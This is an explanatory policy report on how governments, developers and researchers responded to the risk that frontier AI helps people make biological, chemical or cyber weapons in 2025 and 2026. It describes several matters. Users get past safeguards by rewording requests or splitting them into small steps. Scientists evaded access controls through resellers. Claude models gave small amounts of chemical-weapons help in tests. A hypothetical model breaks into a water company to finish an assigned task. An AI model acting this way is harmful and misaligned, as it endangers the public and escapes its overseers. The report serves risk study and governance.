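# Government and international responses to catastrophic misuse of frontier AI, 2025 to early 2026

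## What catastrophic misuse is and who was acting on it at the start of 2025

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass casualties or very large damage, mainly through biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Examples would include a group using a chatbot's guidance to grow and release a dangerous virus, or a gang using a chatbot to disable a country's hospitals. Governments began treating the danger as a shared concern in 2023. By January 2025 several had offices to test AI models for this risk, but hardly any had a law on it in force.

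Evidence of the risk then grew faster than the law changed. During 2025, several developers released new models with extra protections because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Over 30 countries and international organisations had advisers on the report.

### The terms

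A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-5 was when it came out in 2025. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a chemical reaction.

Some definitions of frontier AI rest on capability and others on the computing power used in training. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 used capability in their joint statement, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It concerns models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also use capability and decline to set a threshold for size or computing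 power. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier models as those that take more computing power to train than any before them. Capability is what matters, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. They can work out the computing power needed for training beforehand and use it as a rough proxy. Under either definition the threshold keeps rising, and a model that falls below it still has the abilities that first caused concern.

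Official documents use the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Examples are, respectively, nerve agents, cultured anthrax, bombs that scatter radioactive material, and nuclear warheads. CBRN does not include cyberattacks, though most developers' safety policies treat them alongside it. Anyone who wants a CBRN weapon must obtain physical material, while a cyberattacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

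How much a model adds to the danger depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with it than with the other tools available. A model that recites a laboratory protocol gives almost no uplift if a search engine can find the same protocol in five minutes. A model that can work out from a photograph why a novice's culture failed may give a lot. Researchers measure this with an uplift study, in which they compare how well one group does a task with the model and another does it with only the internet. Testing people on actual weapons work could break security laws or the treaties against such weapons, so researchers usually substitute a harmless related task, such as culturing a low-risk bacterium.

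Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, check who holds an account and watch for suspicious patterns of use. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the model should refuse, and if it doesn't, a filter should block the answer. Developers combine these measures because each one can fail. Bengio and colleagues found that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into small, innocent-looking steps.

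Most of these layers depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Open-weight models, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can run elsewhere because anyone can download, run and alter their weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's answers. (Open-weight is not quite open source, since the developer usually keeps the training code and data.) A person with a copy can remove the trained refusals and run the model offline, where no one can monitor it, and the developer cannot recall it. This freedom also helps researchers and small firms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a safeguard on a closed model gives about a year of protection before a similar ability is free to download.

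### Misuse by a person and a model acting on its own

At Bletchley, the governments named two sources of danger: "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Only the first is catastrophic misuse. A hacker who tells a model to break into a water company is misusing it. But if an engineer asks a model to repair some software, and the model breaks into the water company because that looks like the shortest way to finish the job, nobody intended harm and the fault lies in the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues classify such behaviour as a malfunction. Its extreme form is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it.

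Automation makes this slightly less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists, cites a report by the developer Anthropic that attackers had misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. The attacks still count as misuse because people intended the harm, however few of the steps they carried out themselves.

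The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The police can arrest a hacker, a company can close their account, and a supplier can refuse to sell ingredients to a would-be poisoner. None of these measures addresses a model that attacks without being told to. Testing helps with both problems, which is one reason the same office often handles both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for US policymakers, advises them to ask anyone with a proposal which risk it is meant to address: accident, adversarial misuse or loss of control.

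Malicious use also includes fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, which are far more common than catastrophic misuse and do harm every day. Governments can learn from these harms as they happen because the scale is smaller, but they cannot plan to learn about an engineered epidemic that way.

### The position in January 2025

The American government moved first, on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it. This one singled out models that could, among other things, substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons, or enable powerful cyberattacks. According to *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, by the business research group The Conference Board, it also contained provisions for developers to share information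 about the safety of their models with the government. Belfield sorted the duties then taking shape into four groups: companies were to tell the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical and computer security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and hand over the results of safety tests.

The Bletchley summit opened two days after the signing. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the European Union. Their declaration acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It set out an agenda of shared research and national policies "based on risk", but it placed no duties on companies and set no dates except for another meeting. A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists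 ten countries, not including China, along with the EU and ten companies that recognised the importance of working together on safety testing.

The Bletchley summit's more lasting result was a new kind of public body. Britain used the summit to launch what a minister described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute, to build the state's own capacity to test models. The United States set up a counterpart the same month within its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million, while the American one had an allocation of $10 million in March 2024. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea also had institutes by the end of 2024. The summit also commissioned a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

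At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link the institutes in a network, and 16 developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. These policies state which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU's AI Act, a binding law, entered into force that August, but its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year.

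Belfield wrote in September 2024 that frontier AI regulation had become government policy in the United States, China, the EU and the UK. President Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis of the American policy, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148. The White House later confirmed the revocation to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Conference Board noted that the move had been coming since the transition because of concern that the order stifled innovation, and that it was unclear whether a new order would follow.

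At the end of January 2025, the US federal government, the UK and the EU had no rule in operation that required a frontier developer to tell the government how its newest model could help an attacker. They had institutes that could test a model if the company agreed, and promises that the companies had written themselves.

### What a government can do

Testing comes first because the other tools depend on it. Examiners give a model dangerous questions and tasks and record how far it gets. Testing does not prevent misuse by itself, but it can reveal anything a model can do if the examiners have proper access to the model and know what to try.

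Governments can obtain voluntary promises from any willing company, in any country, within months and without a parliamentary majority, but courts will not enforce them. Disclosure laws make part of such promises compulsory. California's SB 53, for example, imposes transparency requirements on developers' safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such a law can require a company to disclose what it knows about its own models, but it applies only within the lawmaker's territory and leaves the company to decide whether to release a model.

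Licensing requires a developer to get the state's permission to train or release a model, so the state can intervene before the public has access. Belfield compares approval of a training run with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. The weakness of this approach is that the regulator must be able to judge such an argument about a technology its own makers do not fully understand. American policy has avoided licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later order by President Trump, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, as an attempt to expand voluntary oversight without requiring licensing or preclearance.

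Export controls apply to hardware and, through it, affect developers abroad. They work best when few firms make the goods. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good under nuclear export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made huge concentrations of chips unnecessary. Chip controls also come too late for a model whose weights are already on the internet.

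Controls on materials apply after someone has learned how to make a weapon but before they have made one. A company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer regardless of which model the customer used or whether anyone had removed its safeguards. This makes such controls a natural complement to open-weight models. They do not protect against cyberattacks, because there is no ingredient to withhold.

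Criminal law applies to the attacker and sometimes to preparations for an attack. Governments need not wait for a special AI offence to use it. The 2026 order, for example, told the Justice Department to prioritise AI-assisted cybercrime under existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Criminal law is least effective against the people who matter most here, such as a hacker working for a foreign state or a terrorist who does not expect to survive.

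### Timeline, January 2025 to spring 2026

- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 29 January 2025: The first International AI Safety Report appears.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the final statement of the Paris AI Action Summit. Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- 5 May 2025: President Trump orders a revision of the federal framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.
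- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with heightened safeguards against CBRN misuse.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 10 July 2025: The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
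- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- November 2025: Anthropic reports the misuse of its model in largely automated cyberattacks.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an order directed against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers. The network of safety institutes takes a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
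- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 22 January 2026: South Korea's framework law on AI takes effect.
- 3 February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appears.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.

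## Establishing how much AI helps attackers

A government considering restrictions on a model needs to estimate how much it would help attackers (its "uplift"), but nobody can measure this directly for a real weapon. In 2025 and 2026 officials had to rely on indirect evidence: written tests of what models know, trials in which novices did harmless related work, developers' judgements and, later, records of misuse. The results did not always agree. For example, a model could outscore most virologists on a written test but make little difference to what novices achieved in a laboratory.

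### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025 by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures whether someone can work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong. Scientists usually learn this from colleagues and their own failures, so the test is a better proxy for practical help than textbook questions are. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer must pick out all the true ones, which is why even specialists score low. The virologists who took it had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI or a colleague. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports their average score as 22.2%. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) OpenAI's o3, the leading model on the test, outscored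 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

Whether a model is at "expert level" depends on the test and on the expert. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports test results for ChatGPT Agent, a system released in July 2025 that can browse the web and run code, and for other models. On 350 unpublished virology questions, every model beat the average human score of 40%, including the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never classed as dangerous. Because every model passed, this test cannot help a government decide which models to worry about. On a second test, which asked for a correction, in the model's own words, to a serious error in a laboratory protocol, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On a third, about know-how that rarely gets written down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat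 the experts' consensus score of 80%.

Open models now get high scores, as closed models already did. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open-weight model built for programming scored about as well as human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and on a companion test about dangerous human pathogens. Other open models did as well or better.

All these tests measure whether a model can answer an examiner's well-formed questions. A novice has to know what to ask, describe what went wrong, recognise a bad answer and then carry out a good one by hand.

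### Why developers added safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of its safety policy that it had not used before. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that the tier is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use CBRN weapons. The policy also requires the stricter protections if Anthropic has not established that a model is far enough below that level. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections.

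Anthropic's evidence was mixed. In one trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Institute lists no comparable trial at any of six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio and colleagues describe the help from Claude as substantial compared with the internet alone. But the groups were small, and the trial tested only planning, not the ability to carry out the plan. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes a passage from Anthropic in which specialists who probed the model saw much higher risk in parts of the process, but the model still made "critical errors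 that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said of the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for "High". It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to that threshold and that several minor improvements could together push a model over it. OpenAI's *GPT-5* records the same classification and explanation for the reasoning version of the company's next main model. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early-warning alert for chemical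 and biological risk.

Failing to rule out a danger is a weaker finding than showing one. To show that a model is dangerous, a developer would need evidence that people get further towards a weapon with it than without it. Developers hardly needed such evidence for earlier models, which could not answer a weapon-maker's questions and so could not help much. Once models did well on the tests, that reassurance was gone, but good scores did not prove that a novice could succeed with a model's help. Companies had to decide on safeguards without that proof. An unnecessary filter uses some computing power and occasionally blocks a legitimate biologist, whereas a missing one might contribute to mass deaths, so extra safeguards made sense even on thin evidence. The same evidence would give less support to a government considering a ban, because a ban does far more harm than a filter if the danger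 turns out to be small.

Under ASL-3, input and output filters block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They are mainly meant to stop users from extracting long chains of detailed help through a general method of bypassing the safeguards, not to catch every fact that a chemistry textbook already contains. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

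The classifications also changed the grounds for claiming safety. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. That claim no longer holds if the safeguards fail. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that also works on biosecurity, nevertheless recommended OpenAI's precaution as a model for other developers.

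### Trials with novices

Two studies published in February 2026 examined how much of a model's knowledge a novice can use. Their results differed greatly, largely because one study took place at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Access to several frontier models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on the human-pathogen test, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but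 scored lower on general molecular biology.

The exception was a long virology design exercise, in which the internet group scored slightly higher than the AI group, 58.2% to 53.4%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the AI's advantage, which lay in finding the right source. An omission from the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the exercise.

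The models often did better alone than the novices using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to use them well. Almost 90% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. That is a poor result for the safeguards, but the tasks were examination questions on dual-use biology, and a filter built to stop weapons requests might reasonably allow many of them. The study was also weakened because only ten people supplied the written answers, some participants had experience in evaluating AI, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

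In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77). The models ran without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and AI training, and they had to find the right materials in a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

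The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes in all, too few to detect a moderate effect, so this result does not show that AI gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it, though the data count against a tenfold increase. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a range that includes no effect.

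The difference between the groups was clearer in partial progress, where the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

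### The dispute over laboratory skill

Sceptics took the bench trial as confirmation that written tests overstate the danger. Ho and Berg had asked in June 2025 whether developers' tests measured the risk of a real weapon at all. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to put into words. The sceptics' view also has some support from OpenAI's own advisers, seven biosafety and biosecurity experts who each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT Agent. They rated its answers highly but found mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

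Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that treating tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. The bench trial also gives them some support. Five novices finished the core sequence in eight weeks with only the internet for help, so the practical barrier is high but some beginners can get over it. But they had a stocked laboratory, didn't have to work in secret, and weren't handling anything that could kill them.

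Another objection is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. Models may also convey some tacit knowledge themselves, for instance by commenting on a video of someone's technique. So the trial is good evidence about the models that worried governments in 2025, but weak evidence about those of December 2026.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report came out two weeks before the bench trial, took a middle position. They found that AI matched or exceeded experts on many tests relevant to biological weapons, but that the evidence of real-world uplift was mixed and the effect on actual risk was substantially uncertain. They also highlighted specialised biological tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to design proteins or analyse genomes. One study they cite judged that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for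 misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. General-purpose models can now operate some of these tools for people who lack the training to use them.

The two novice trials did not include people who already have the skills. OpenAI's experts thought graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience would gain most from ChatGPT Agent, because they could use its knowledge and notice its errors. Bengio and colleagues say it is still debated whether AI matters more for making trained people faster or for making novices capable.

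### The September 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no company that had published such detailed evidence before. Several of the scientists were doing state-supported research. The users were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they hid their location or went through resellers.

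In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work, at a military research institute, could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request led investigators to a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and informed the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began using other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

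In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models kept this person on the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited, mostly clerical help with data and study design. In the third, a customer of another reseller had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on viruses of the smallpox family in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned toxins, and their stated aims were largely medical. The filters mostly did not block this work because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge the intentions of specialists.

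Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified and changed its safeguards. It reported no completed weapon and no attack. It does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and presents the cases as evidence of dual-use research by state-linked institutions, not of an imminent threat. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the findings before publication, went further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that the disclosure had added to calls for Washington to halt the rapid advance of American AI. Because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, outsiders cannot check whether its reading or Weber's is right.

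The cases show that skilled people with access to pathogens want these models badly enough to evade controls. They also make the bench trial less reassuring for governments, because virologists already have basic lab skills. Anthropic is confident that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

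### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Bengio and colleagues found that chemical risk had received less attention, and both novice trials covered only biology. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests because it considers a biological attack potentially more severe, and it uses the results as an indicator for chemistry. Its "High" classification in biology and chemistry therefore rests almost entirely on biological tests. Inferring chemical risk from these results is shaky because advice would help the two kinds of attacker at different points. A pathogen can multiply and spread by itself, while a chemical attacker has to make or obtain the whole quantity.

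Published results concern narrower questions. In February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported new tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer, knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The tests showed that the models did not refuse reliably, but did not measure how much further a person would get with the help. Bengio and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic instead, but designing a molecule is only the first step in making one.

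More evidence may be slow to arrive because the legal limits on realistic weapons trials apply here too, and developers sometimes withhold sensitive results. The shortage of published findings therefore does not indicate that the risk is low.

### Cyberattacks

Governments can directly observe the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations, but did not find strong evidence that AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

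AI systems' measured hacking ability rose quickly but unevenly. In the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in real software. Another came in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional one. In July 2025 OpenAI had its models attack a simulated network of a small online shop. None could complete the attack unaided or with a rough plan, but they could when testers supplied part of the code. OpenAI therefore rated ChatGPT Agent below "High" for cyber capability.

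Bengio and colleagues show that AI improved on four separate cyber tests but give no single rate of improvement. Their closest figure is for programming in general. At the start of 2026, AI could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. An attack also requires a model to keep track of a long operation and recover from its own errors, and models were still bad at both.

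Real attacks changed over the same period. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI did 80–90% of the work. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. By September, Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or coordinated most of the operations in its latest set of cases, and that lone individuals were running campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show what attackers can now do but not how common such attacks are.

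Attack statistics do not show how much of the damage is due to AI. The volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware groups rose by 92.7% in a year, but Bengio and colleagues think AI's contribution to the growth in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also make attacks look more frequent. Defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a model that is very good at finding them could make computer systems more or less secure, depending on who gets to use it first.

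## Setting the point at which government acts

Because the evidence is so uneven, a government that waits for proof may act too late, and one that acts on the first alarming test may be stuck with rules that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers have mostly dealt with it by choosing in advance a fact about a model that triggers duties, even if nobody has yet shown that the model is dangerous. That fact can be the amount of computing power used to train it, an ability it shows in tests, or the amount of harm it could plausibly cause.

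### Computing power

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The number is known before training starts, and the rules don't affect small firms, which never come near it. Belfield points out that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so the rules affect only those companies, and compliance costs them little compared with the run itself.

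Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, current text). The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

California and South Korea set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's. California's SB 53 also counts any further training the developer does after the original run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). South Korea also requires that the model use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant effect on fundamental rights (Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update*, 2026).

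Estimates of who is covered by the same threshold vary widely. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the Californian law covers about five to eight companies. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the South Korean government believed no model anywhere met its criteria when the law took effect. The extra Korean conditions may account for the difference. Developers also seldom publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it.

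Such an estimate needs only two facts about a model. Training takes roughly 6 operations for each parameter and each token. The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up the training text. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

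6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than two-fifths of California's. European regulators would therefore presume that the model carries systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model. To cross California's threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens, or do further training with more than 1.5 times the computing power of the original run.

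Compute is a reasonable guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability. The calculation would give the same result if Meta had replaced every biology paper in the training text with unrelated text of equal length, so it gives no information about weapons.

A threshold based on training compute works least well for specialised biological tools. A program that designs proteins learns from a narrow body of data and can be useful with far less training than a chatbot needs. Even a very large one would fall outside California's SB 53, which covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. In the EU, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. President Biden's revoked order set a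 separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but neither California nor the EU has an equivalent.

Compute thresholds also miss some of the ways general-purpose models improve. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. California counts the computing power used for later training, but neither California nor the EU counts what a model uses while answering a question. A developer can therefore get better answers to hard scientific questions by letting a model reason for longer, without adding to the legal total. Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they let later developers reach the same ability with less training.

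A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models, because as hardware improves, ordinary models will cross a threshold that lawmakers set for exceptional ones. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030.

The EU has several ways to correct such errors. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering set criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces these criteria, which include the model's number of parameters and the quality or size of its training data. The Commission can also change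 the threshold without a new Act, and is reviewing it.

California has less room to adjust its threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature would have to act on them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute meets both criteria well, so the review is more likely to change the compute threshold than to replace compute as the measure.

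### What a model can do

A capability threshold applies to the danger more directly. It covers a small model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen and exempts a huge one that cannot. But nobody knows whether a model has crossed the threshold until someone has trained and tested it, and by then a thief could already steal it. The result also depends on the test. On OpenAI's 2025 tests, a legal threshold set at the human score would have covered every model if it used the virology questions and none if it used the protocol task.

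Legislators have left most of this work to the companies. The EU's phrase "high impact capabilities" does not specify any particular ability, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe thresholds of their own choosing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, covers the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, according to figures from METR's comparison quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

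OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds are both based on help to non-specialists, but the companies' policies on cyberattacks differ much more. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording and found that OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the consequences, namely whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold, though an earlier version had listed the category and left the threshold undecided.

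The wording also leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI's policy defines "High" capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, found that OpenAI's policy gives no probabilities for any of the specific risks it covers. OpenAI does set test scores in advance, but these only indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, and the company decides whether it has.

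There is a good argument for giving governments a larger part in setting the threshold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on a meeting about standard risk tiers, concluded that the threat depends on users' abilities and surroundings as well as on the model. A developer knows its model well but has little idea how many groups are trying to make nerve agents. A security service may know that, and could say which kinds of help would matter most to those groups.

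### The size of the harm

The third trigger is the damage itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, which for CBRN weapons means that the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one. The definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so it includes a rough test of uplift.

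The cyberattack part of California's definition covers only attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It therefore seems to fit an AI system acting alone better than a criminal using one. Even a far more destructive version of the attacks that Anthropic described in September 2026 might not meet the definition, because people were still in charge.

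The single-incident rule has a similar effect. If a gang used a model to attack 1,000 small firms, costing each firm $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold.

A harm threshold makes explicit what the law is meant to prevent, and it does not go out of date when the technology changes. The choice of number is political. The threshold was more than 100 people in an analysis of an earlier draft for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and more than 50 in a later analysis for the same committee.

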